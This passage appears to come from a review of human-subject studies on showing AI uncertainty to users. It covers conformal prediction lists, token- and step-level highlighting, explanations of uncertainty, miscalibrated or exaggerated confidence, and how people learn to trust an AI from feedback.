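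People were significantly more accurate with conformal lists than with top-three lists in all three tasks. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with top-three lists. The conformal lists helped most when they contained a single answer. Conformal lists did not consistently make people faster, perhaps because reading a list takes time.

None of the groups saw only the model's top answer, so the experiment doesn't show that a list is better than a single suggestion. In the emotion task, the top answer was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting it. The same was true for names, but not for objects.

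Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared conformal lists with other AI displays in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Their 600 participants each labelled 16 photographs with no AI, the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal list. The top answers came with the model's probabilities. On easy photographs, people did no better with the conformal lists than with the other AI displays, and sometimes did worse. People did better with the conformal lists on photographs that the researchers had altered with effects such as blur, frost or snow, especially when the lists were short. The model had not been trained on such images, and its probabilities were less reliable on them.

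Some lists were too long to read. The model chose among 1,000 categories, and the researchers built lists for 25,000 unaltered photographs. More than half the lists had at most one entry, but 1,179 had over 100. A long list correctly shows that the model is very uncertain, but the reader still has to choose among many possible answers.

Even moderate differences in list length can matter. When Cresswell and colleagues increased the average length in the emotion task from 2.5 to 2.8 answers, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference could be due to chance. The drop came mainly from having fewer one-answer lists, since people did about equally well with lists of the same length in both versions.

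It is less clear how much freedom people should have to reject the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) found, in a study of 2,751 people labelling photographs, that people were more accurate when they had to choose from the list than when they could choose another answer. The restriction prevents people from wrongly rejecting a list that contains the true answer, but it guarantees an error when the true answer is missing, even if the person would have got it right alone.

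Suppose a doctor must choose a diagnosis from a list, the true diagnosis is missing from 10 lists in 100, and the doctor would otherwise have got five of those cases right. The restriction then loses five correct diagnoses, so it has to add more than five in the other 90 cases to be worthwhile. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) proposes a way to limit how often this harm occurs, but finds that reducing it also lowers average accuracy. A doctor who suspects melanoma in patient A should be free to say so, even if it isn't on the list.

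Lists can also help some groups more than others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports that lists usually improved accuracy but widened the gap between groups in two of three tasks. Making the lists contain the true answer equally often for every group tended to widen the gap further. One likely reason is that the groups the model is less accurate for then get longer lists, which are less useful.

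### Which format for which task

A percentage suits someone who has to weigh one kind of mistake against another. If missing a melanoma is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary test, the doctor should test whenever the chance of melanoma is above about 2%. A label such as "low risk" doesn't show whether a patient is above that level. The percentage has to be calibrated, though, and the screen should show what it is a percentage of.

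A label or coloured light can be enough when every operator should act at the same level of confidence, because the designer can make it change at that level. Some people Warren and colleagues interviewed also thought "high confidence" was enough for simple questions. Labels work less well for comparing several options, since two quite different scores can get the same colour.

A list is most useful when the operator can take steps to decide between its answers. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians said they would use lists to rule out conditions that make a treatment risky, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) gives a breast cancer example in which one patient's list contained "indeterminate" and two cancer types that differed in their level of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. The doctor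 could see that the uncertainty was about HER2 and order a test for it.

In that study, the lists still contained the right label in 79.7% of the cases where the model's top answer was wrong. This figure means little without the length of the lists, because a list of every possible label would score 100%. The study also did not test whether doctors made better decisions when they used the lists.

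There is too little evidence to choose between numbers and charts. Marusich and colleagues found a small gain from adding a good estimate but none from changing how the chart presented it, and the traffic-light experiment found opposite effects for different emails. Most participants in these experiments were also not experts in the task.

It is also unclear whether lists should include probabilities. Cresswell and colleagues deliberately left out both the probabilities and the model's ranking. In Subramanian and colleagues' 2020 experiment, people rated the task as much harder with five suggestions in alphabetical order than with five in ranked order (4.3 compared with 2.7 out of 5), although their accuracy did not differ significantly. Ranking a list therefore seems sensible. Trustworthy percentages are harder to add because the data needed to calibrate them grows very quickly with the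 number of possible answers. A developer may have enough past cases to build a reliable list but not enough for a reliable percentage beside each answer.

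## Showing which part of an answer is doubtful and why

A single confidence value for a long answer doesn't show the reader which part to check. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can drink grapefruit juice with a new medicine. It answers no and gives three reasons: an enzyme in the gut breaks down some medicines before they reach the blood, grapefruit blocks that enzyme, and this medicine is one of those the enzyme breaks down. The model's confidence in these statements is 95%, 95% and 60%. If all three must be right and their errors are independent, its confidence in the whole argument is

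$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.60 \approx 0.54$$

A score of 54% is a reason to doubt the answer, but it doesn't show which part is doubtful. A separate score for each statement would show the reader to look up the third, perhaps in the medicine's leaflet. It might also help to know why confidence in that statement is low. The training data may contain little about such a new medicine, or the sources may disagree.

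### Scores for answers, steps and words

A developer can ask the model to rate its uncertainty about a whole answer. The developer can also get scores for individual steps by having the model split its answer into separate statements and rate each one. Scores for single words usually come from token probabilities. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) calculates a word's uncertainty as one minus the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

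Word scores, which look the most precise, measure how predictable the wording is, and that can have little to do with the facts. In the grapefruit answer, the model could write that grapefruit "blocks", "inhibits" or "stops" the enzyme. If it gives these words probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, "blocks" gets an uncertainty of 60%, although all three words express the same fact. If the model has learned something false about the medicine, it may give a crucial wrong word a probability of 98%. A display based on these scores would highlight "blocks" and leave the wrong word unmarked.

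Comparing the meanings of repeated answers can solve the problem with synonyms, but it can't detect errors that the model makes every time. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring short stretches of text, warns that when only part of an answer is highlighted, readers may assume the rest has been checked.

### Highlighting in computer code

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested word-level highlighting with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer corrected three pieces of code written by OpenAI's Codex model, with up to ten minutes for each. One piece had no highlights, one had highlights on the tokens with the lowest probabilities, and one had highlights on the tokens that a programmer was most likely to change.

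To find the tokens people were likely to change, the researchers had asked other programmers to correct the same code. They highlighted every token that at least four of the six had edited. The two methods highlighted almost the same amount of code, 205 and 203 characters.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
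| Tests the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Rating of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens did not help programmers on any measure. They changed 26% of the highlighted tokens and 19% of the others, so the highlights were a poor guide to what needed changing. Many highlights fell on words such as "class", "if" and "return", where correct code could have continued in several ways. In one task, the highlights missed a wrong function name.

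Programmers finished significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones. The difference in tests passed could be due to chance.

The edit-based highlights came from people who had already corrected the same code, so they show what is possible when the predictions are very good. A real product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet, perhaps by learning from records of programmers' past changes. Even the edit-based highlights missed an error in a task about converting numbers to base 7. They marked only an unnecessary zero. Deleting it made the code pass every test, but the code still failed in one case that the tests did not cover.

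### Medical answers marked at three levels

Villavicencio and colleagues compared three levels of detail in an experiment with 192 participants. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four of them. Before deciding, participants could open links in the AI's answer or search the web.

There were four groups of 48 people. One saw no uncertainty scores, and another saw a bar with one score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty.

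| | No scores | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Final answers that were right | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Word-level shading made participants about six percentage points more likely to agree with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. It therefore did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, and because the AI was wrong half the time, the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, the same shift would have raised accuracy by nearly five points. Anything else that made people agree with the AI more often, including shading random words, would also have raised accuracy in that case.

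Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks reassure people, which could happen if most of an answer is unshaded. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

The diagram of steps did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but it reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group without scores, and clicked links on 32%, compared with 56%. The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain because the paper's separate click rates for right and wrong answers (12% and 20%) don't average to 32%.

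Less checking would do little harm if people skipped it only when the AI was right. Participants who saw the diagram searched on 16% of the questions the AI got right and 34% of those it got wrong, so the checks they skipped may have been mostly of right answers. They still accepted as many wrong answers as people who saw no scores. The questions were hard enough that searching often did not help. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident but got only half the answers right.

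It is also unclear whether the scores caused the drop in checking. The diagram gave participants extra arguments to read, and one participant explained that they did not check because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". The three displays also differed in how the researchers calculated the scores and whether they used a bar, a diagram or shading. The researchers argue that each level of detail needs its own method and format. Varying the method and format along with the detail makes the displays more realistic, but it means the experiment could not isolate the effect of detail.

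### Randomness or lack of knowledge

Telling people why a model is uncertain might help where showing them which part of its answer is doubtful did not. When a model predicts the price of a house, its uncertainty is epistemic if it has learned from few similar houses, and aleatoric if similar houses sell for very different prices.

*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people respond differently to these two causes. In the first experiment, 80 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a price range from a simulated AI, and could then revise their estimates. Half were told that the width of the range came from "data uncertainty" (aleatoric), and half that it came from "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). All had to pass a test on what their term meant.

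The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the middle of the AI's range:

$$W = \frac{\text{revised estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{middle of AI's range} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first guesses $200,000, sees a range centred on $300,000 and changes the guess to $260,000 has a score of 0.6, because the guess moved 60% of the way to the centre of the range. Scores fell as the ranges widened but did not differ significantly between the two labels. Reliance seemed to fall faster when the cause of the uncertainty was a lack of knowledge, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

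In a second experiment, another 80 people each estimated 16 prices. Half saw only the AI's range, and the other half also saw separate ratings for the two kinds of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". Average reliance was 0.48 with the range alone and 0.45 with the ratings, not a significant difference. Again, people responded about equally to the two kinds of uncertainty. Reliance averaged 0.88 when both ratings were very low and 0.18 when both were very high.

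In an exploratory analysis, the ratings seemed to make people completely reject advice more often when either kind of uncertainty was high, though the evidence was weaker for epistemic uncertainty. Holstein and colleagues did not measure whether these rejections improved the estimates. Each rating compared one kind of uncertainty about a house only with the same kind for other houses. A kind of uncertainty could therefore be rated "very high" even if it added little to the total range, and people may have rejected useful advice as a result.

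### What an operator can do about each cause

In theory, the cause of uncertainty should affect whose estimate an operator follows. Suppose a house's price is the average for houses of its kind plus a random amount with variance $\sigma^2$. If the machine's estimate of that average is off by $e_m$ and the operator's by $e_o$, their expected squared errors are

$$\sigma^2 + e_m^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2 + e_o^2$$

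The random part of the error is the same for the buyer's guess and the machine's estimate, so it doesn't affect which is better. Aleatoric uncertainty is a reason for the buyer to leave room in the budget for a higher price, but not to trust their own guess over the machine's. Epistemic uncertainty makes a large machine error $e_m$ more likely, which is a reason to look for another estimate.

People don't necessarily follow this reasoning. Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, asked 240 people to predict health insurance costs with help from an AI. Participants relied on the AI less when they saw either kind of uncertainty than when they saw none. The drop was larger for aleatoric uncertainty, the opposite of what the calculation implies. Perhaps people take randomness to mean the prediction is worthless and overlook that the same randomness affects their own guess.

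The calculation assumes that the operator and the machine have the same facts. Holstein and colleagues point out that knowing additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Their participants saw only the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the average income in the area. A buyer who visits the house and finds a leaking roof can explain part of what looked random. It would then be a mistake to treat the uncertainty as unavoidable and plan for every outcome.

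A developer can reduce epistemic uncertainty by training the model on more examples, but an operator usually can't. The operator can instead ask someone who knows similar cases. Holstein and colleagues suggest that a medical system could report its epistemic uncertainty about a rare disease so that doctors know to consult another expert.

A specific reason would therefore help an operator more than either label. An operator who reads "the training data contained few houses in this area" would know to ask a local estate agent, and one who reads "the condition of the roof is unknown" would know to inspect it.

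How people respond to a doubtful statement in a chatbot's answer also depends on the kind of statement. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 daily chatbot users to mark doubtful parts of long answers and describe what they would do next. They would usually search the web for a name or date, because that was quick to check. If the wording was vague or a term was unfamiliar, they preferred to ask the chatbot to explain. When a whole passage seemed doubtful, they tended to ask for a new version, compare it with another model's answer or skip it. They often left minor points unresolved.

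### Explaining the uncertainty in words

A system can also explain its answer, which may help people decide whether to believe it. Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, tested confidence values with and without explanations. They asked 112 people (120 according to the paper's summary) to predict whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year. Participants saw the AI's prediction alone, with its probability, with additional accuracy figures, or with all of these and an explanation of which facts most influenced the prediction.

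The uncertainty estimates alone improved accuracy, mainly when the person was unsure and the model was confident. Explanations instead helped participants identify which facts influenced the model's output and predict what it would do. Papantonis and Belle note that a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues also found that adding explanations to confidence values did not improve accuracy further.

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE, a method that explains a model's uncertainty rather than its prediction. The model reads a claim and several pieces of evidence, then judges whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. Its uncertainty is highest when it divides its probability evenly among the three verdicts. CLUE finds pairs of phrases that influenced the verdict and labels each pair as agreeing,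 disagreeing or unrelated. The model then uses the three most important pairs to explain its uncertainty.

To test whether the explanations reflected the model's real uncertainty, the researchers inserted random words into the text. The more an inserted word changed the model's uncertainty, the more often faithful explanations should mention it. With an ordinary prompt, the correlation was between −0.13 and −0.03, so the explanations were slightly more likely to mention words that mattered less. With the best version of CLUE, it was between 0.02 and 0.10, which is better but still weak.

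Twelve people also ranked three explanations, one from an ordinary prompt and two from different versions of CLUE. They put a CLUE explanation first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. These figures are only slightly above the 67% expected from random ranking, since two of the three explanations came from CLUE.

Several of the same researchers then tested whether such explanations change decisions. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people evaluate an AI's verdicts on eight claims. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or say that more research was needed. One group saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, another saw explanations of its verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used.

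| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict | 52% | 58% | 54% |
| Used it when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used it when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

Explaining the uncertainty did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdicts, right or wrong. One likely reason is that people without explanations could open the evidence with one click and judge the verdicts from it. Some participants also found the uncertainty explanations confusing. In an example about whether a windmill can produce more energy than it takes to build, the explanation listed the similarity between "expended to" and "invested in building" as a reason for lower certainty. That may reflect how the model arrived at its score, but it gives a reader no good reason to doubt the verdict.

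### Whether more detail makes people more careful

These experiments don't support the idea that more detail about uncertainty generally makes people more careful. People can be careful by rejecting an answer, checking it or being less confident in their own conclusion, and a display can affect each of these differently. The diagram of steps in the medical experiment made people less confident in their conclusions but also less likely to check the answer.

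People seem to have partly relied on both that diagram and the written explanations in the fact-checking experiment instead of checking outside sources. This can save time, but an explanation from the same model may repeat its mistake, while a source document is more likely to reveal it.

Details about what is doubtful may be more useful if they lead readers to check the answer. Mei and colleagues built U-Lens, which highlights doubtful words, sentences and passages, ranks them by how much they need checking, and explains why each is doubtful. It also suggests next steps, such as searching the web or asking the chatbot to clarify. For most highlights, the ranking uses a model that estimates whether the statement is true. The researchers trained and tested that model on 7,059 pieces of text that another AI had checked with web searches, so U-Lens doesn't treat a word as an error just because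 it had a low probability.

A study compared U-Lens with labels showing low, medium or high support for each sentence. The 18 participants had to prepare texts for a teammate but could check only a few statements. With U-Lens, they used their checks more efficiently and reported a lower workload. But U-Lens differed from the labels in several ways, so the study doesn't separate the effects of the locations, reasons, ranking and suggested actions.

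The researchers also chose texts with a moderate number of errors, written by a small model, Qwen3-8B. A stronger model would make fewer errors, so more of the highlighted statements could be right. Readers who keep checking highlights and finding nothing wrong may start to ignore them, as people do with alarms that are usually false.

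## What happens when the stated confidence is wrong

An operator can notice, understand and act on a confidence value and still make a worse decision because the value is wrong. A value that is too high encourages over-reliance on the machine, and one that is too low encourages under-reliance. Suppose a doctor working alone would diagnose 75 scans out of 100 correctly. If a machine reports 90% confidence on all of them but is right on only 65, a doctor who believes it will follow it and get ten fewer right. If it reports 60% but is right on 90, the doctor will ignore it and get 15 fewer right than the machine would have.

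### Labels that point the wrong way

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on ten puzzles. That was still more than most people could solve alone, since participants in a pilot study got only about 26% right.

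On eight puzzles the confidence label matched the advice, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven it was mismatched, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. On the other five the confidence was medium. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the matched puzzles and by only 2 on the mismatched ones.

The researchers also used odds ratios to compare harmful responses to advice with helpful ones. A ratio above 1 means the harmful response was more common.

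| | Matched label | Mismatched label |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong advice, compared with keeping a right answer | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Rejecting right advice, compared with switching to it | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Most people who had solved a puzzle kept their answer even when the AI confidently contradicted it. But most people who had got a puzzle wrong rejected correct advice if it was labeled "low" confidence. Since participants were usually wrong on their own, they had more to lose from rejecting good advice than from accepting bad advice.

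Fregosi and colleagues call the matched trials "calibrated" and the mismatched ones "miscalibrated", but calibration is a property of a set of outputs. Even a perfectly calibrated machine is wrong on one in five of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, and the trial-by-trial definition would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. Every participant also saw the same adviser, so the experiment didn't compare a good adviser with a bad one. That adviser's high and low confidence labels matched whether its answer was correct on 8 of the 15 puzzles, little better than chance.

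Part of the result follows from how mismatch is defined. Wrong advice is mismatched if its stated confidence is high and matched if it is low, so for wrong advice, comparing mismatched with matched trials is the same as comparing high with low confidence. In these trials, people followed "high" more than "low", which hurts them when wrong advice is labeled "high" or correct advice is labeled "low".

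No group saw the advice without labels, so the experiment can't show whether a misleading label is worse than none. Each puzzle had the same label for everyone, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves. The results support the claim that people act on confidence labels even when the labels are misleading. They don't show how much harm a badly calibrated system would do, because such a system's confidence would usually be off by some amount rather than reversed.

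### An adviser whose confidence is ten points off

A better way to test calibration is to give each group of people a different AI adviser. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify the city in each photograph from three options. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence differed between them.

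| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (about right) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

When an AI's stated confidence was off by ten points in either direction, participants lost about 40% of the benefit. Even the badly calibrated AIs helped people on average.

Only 11 of the 42 participants with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and only 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. Most thought their AI's confidence was about right.

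In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, gave feedback after each practice task, and summarised the AI's performance. About three quarters of the participants with a badly calibrated AI recognised the problem, but their results did not significantly improve. People with the overconfident AI accepted its wrong advice less often, but they also trusted its answers less and rejected more correct ones. The warning about the confidence values seems to have made people doubt the answers too, although the AI was right 70% of the time. It would be safer for the developer to correct the confidence values before anyone sees them.

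### What people learn from a track record

People might learn to correct for bad confidence values by seeing how often the machine is right. In Rechkemmer and Yin's *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (2022), 1,224 people each made 40 predictions, with advice from a model, about whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. The model's stated confidence was between 50% and 80% for some people and between 80% and 100% for others. After 20 predictions, each person learned that the model had been right on either 55% or 95% of them, depending on their group.

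In the second half, people with the high-confidence models thought the predictions were more likely to be right, by about half a standard deviation, but didn't follow the predictions more often. The revealed accuracy had a much larger effect on behaviour. People who had seen an accuracy of 95% switched to the model's answer more often than those who had seen 55%, by three quarters of a standard deviation.

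This suggests that a track record can limit the effect of overstated confidence, but 20 predictions are too few to measure a model's accuracy precisely. A model that is right 80% of the time will usually get between 13 and 19 out of 20 right. In the second half, every model was right on 16 of the 20 predictions, so a record of 55% made people too wary and a record of 95% made them too trusting. Because each person saw only high or only low confidence, the experiment doesn't show whether people ignore differences in confidence between one model's answers.

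Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn what a particular AI's confidence values mean. In each of 50 rounds, their 200 participants watched moving coloured dots, saw which colour the AI picked as most common, and judged from its confidence whether it was right. They were told immediately afterwards whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so watching them couldn't help. The AI was right half the time in every group.

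| AI's confidence | When the AI was usually right | Correct judgments, first ten rounds | Correct judgments, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| too high | above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| too low | above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| reversed | below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which a person converts the reported confidence $c$ into a belief $v$ that the AI is right:

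$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is how much the person trusts the AI in general, and $w$ is how strongly they respond to its confidence. Each time the outcome differs from $v$, both numbers shift to reduce the error. When the AI reports 50%, the last term is zero, so the person's belief that the answer is correct depends only on $b$. In the group with the overconfident AI, the estimated $b$ fell from 0.62 to −1.9, which lowered that belief from 65% to 13%. The lower figure was much more accurate, since nearly all of this AI's answers at 50% were wrong.

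Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of the participants shown reversed confidence were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Most of those who failed had learned to ignore the confidence values, but not to treat high values as low and low values as high.

The task made learning easier than it would be with most real systems. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly, so participants only had to find the right cutoff. If the confidence had separated them poorly, no cutoff would have worked well, however much feedback participants received.

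People don't always change their reported estimate of an AI's reliability after feedback. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 7,200 answers, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, their estimate did not change.

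Some of this may be reasonable. The researchers compare people with a rule that treats a prior belief $p$ as if it came from $S$ earlier observations. After $k$ right answers and $f$ wrong ones, the new belief is

$$p' = \frac{Sp + k}{S + k + f}$$

Someone who starts with an estimate of 80%, held as firmly as if it were based on ten observations, should move to 82% after one right answer and 73% after one wrong one. A person who thinks in steps of five or ten percentage points could sensibly stay at 80% after the right answer. Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged estimate may hide a small change of mind. Participants were more likely to change their estimates when the outcome was further from what they expected.

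### When feedback is rare

Many operators seldom find out whether the machine was right. A doctor who sends a child home may never hear that another clinic later found a fracture. With so few known outcomes, the machine's overconfidence is hard to detect.

Suppose software reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. A doctor who learns the outcomes of 50 diagnoses will see about 15 errors, rather than the five expected at 90% accuracy. A doctor who learns only five of the 50 outcomes has a 53% chance of seeing no more than one error. If the software really were right 90% of the time, that chance would be 92%. About half of the doctors who learn only five outcomes would therefore have no clear reason to distrust the software.

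*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much people depend on feedback. Its four experiments varied how often a language model was right, not its stated confidence. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on an always-right model 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, though Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive.

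The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, about the same as guessing. Participants therefore had little knowledge to help them spot a bad argument. People might do better on familiar subjects, but they often consult a chatbot because a subject is unfamiliar.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people lack feedback on a model's performance, they judge it partly by whether it agrees with them in cases where they feel confident. This is a poor test when the person and the model make the same mistakes. A beginner who mistakes a growth centre for a fracture will count the software's same error as evidence that it is reliable.

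### How overconfident language models are

How overconfident a language model appears depends on how its confidence is measured. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with a puzzle task in which the model had to work out which piece a person was describing. GPT-4.1 chose the right piece in 53% of 554 placements. Its token probabilities for the chosen pieces averaged 97%, 44 points above its accuracy. When the researchers asked the same model to state how likely each piece was to be correct, its confidence in the chosen piece averaged 55%.

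The stated confidence values were nearly right on average but distinguished poorly between correct and incorrect answers, with an AUC of 0.65. Rescaling the token probabilities lowered their average to 53% but did not improve their AUC, which went from 0.64 to 0.62.

Newer models have related problems. When Poelitz and colleagues added pieces that looked like the correct one, the error rate across GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty barely increased. The models tended to switch to a look-alike and give it almost as much confidence as they had given the right piece.

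The question-answering tests by Kalai and colleagues provide indirect evidence about other models. All four models scored below zero when each error lost them nine points, so each was right on fewer than 90% of the questions it chose to answer. If they answered only when they were more than 90% confident, as that penalty requires, they were overconfident. But they may also have answered when they were less confident than that, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

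In the puzzle task, unwarranted hedges also led people to reject correct answers. People accepted 87% of a set of 13 correct placements when the model described them plainly, but only 49% when its uncertainty estimate wrongly triggered a hedge. The size of the drop is uncertain because the set was so small.

### When people reject a confident machine

More confidence doesn't always persuade people. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each person read ten accounts, each with a judgment from a fictitious lie detector. The researchers told one group that the detector was 54% accurate and the other that it was 89% accurate. The judgments each group saw were as accurate as the group had been told.

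The detector and the participants used the same scale, coded in the researchers' analysis from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true). Participants moved further from the detector's rating when it was more confident, especially when it indicated a lie. Adding their average adjustment to the middle of each confidence range gives their approximate average rating.

| Detector's judgment | Detector's position | People with the 54% detector | People with the 89% detector |
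|---|---|---|---|
| lie, very confident | 5 | 45 | 31 |
| lie, undecided | 45 | 51 | 53 |
| true, undecided | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| true, very confident | 95 | 72 | 80 |

People discounted very confident accusations, but on average they still leaned towards "lie", and further than they did after an undecided judgment. The scale partly explains why they moved further from the confident accusations. Someone who always answers 50 is 45 points away from a very confident judgment and only five from an undecided one. The scale doesn't explain why people moved further from confident accusations than from equally confident judgments that an account was true.

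Discounting the 89% detector made people less accurate. Their judgments had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the detector alone. With the 54% detector, people did about as well (0.57) as the detector (0.54), so doubting it did not make them less accurate.

Undecided accusations may also account for some of the loss. The researchers assigned confidence at random, so the better detector's undecided accusations were right about as often as its very confident ones. Yet people leaned slightly towards "true" when it was undecided. They would have done better to follow its verdict every time, regardless of its confidence.

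Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their own ability to spot lies. Participants who thought they could outperform the detector did tend to move further from its judgments. They also suggest that people hesitate to call someone a liar because a false accusation can have serious consequences. Their experiment can't confirm this, because its accusations had no consequences and participants earned nothing extra for being right.

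## Fitting the machine's confidence to what the person already knows

Accurate confidence values helped people more than inaccurate ones in the city-photograph experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues. But *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that people gave more right answers when the researchers exaggerated an AI's confidence. Later work proposed that confidence values can be accurate on average and still clash with what the person already knows.

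### Why exaggerated confidence can help

Participants answered 32 two-choice questions in one of four tasks. They judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether someone had a high income. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's answer and confidence on the same scale, and could then change their own. The "AI" was the average answer of an earlier group of people, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

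To decide how much to exaggerate, the researchers first collected about 7,900 responses from 246 people, who changed their response after seeing the advice only about half the time. They trained two small neural networks to predict whether a person would respond to the advice and by how much. They then looked for the change to the AI's confidence that would lead to the best final answers according to these predictions. If the AI's original confidence in its answer was $c$, they displayed a value $c'$ such that

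$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \alpha \ln\frac{c}{1-c} + \beta$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the displayed confidence doesn't change. A positive $\beta$ sets a minimum, so with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$ the AI never displays less than 73%. The best $\beta$ was large, so the AI displayed considerable confidence even in answers little better than a coin toss.

New participants then saw either the original or the exaggerated values. In the United States, exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly every task. Among 100 people in Britain who did the painting or city task, it raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

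The AI was more accurate than people in every task. It answered 78% to 90% of the questions correctly, while people alone answered 64% to 73% correctly, so they stood to gain by following it more often. Suppose a person is 75% sure of one answer and the AI is 80% sure of the other. If the two judgments are independent, the AI's answer has a 57% chance of being right. But someone who switches only when the AI's confidence is at least ten points above their own will keep the worse answer. They would switch if the AI displayed 95% instead of 80%. But so would someone who was 85% sure, whose own answer had a 59% chance of being right.

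Exaggerating the AI's confidence doesn't necessarily help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In a follow-up with 100 people doing the painting task, one version showed the same high confidence for every answer, which gave people no way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Final accuracy was 81.5% with this constant value, 82.7% with the exaggerated values and 79.2% with the original ones. These differences are unreliable because each group had only about 25 people.

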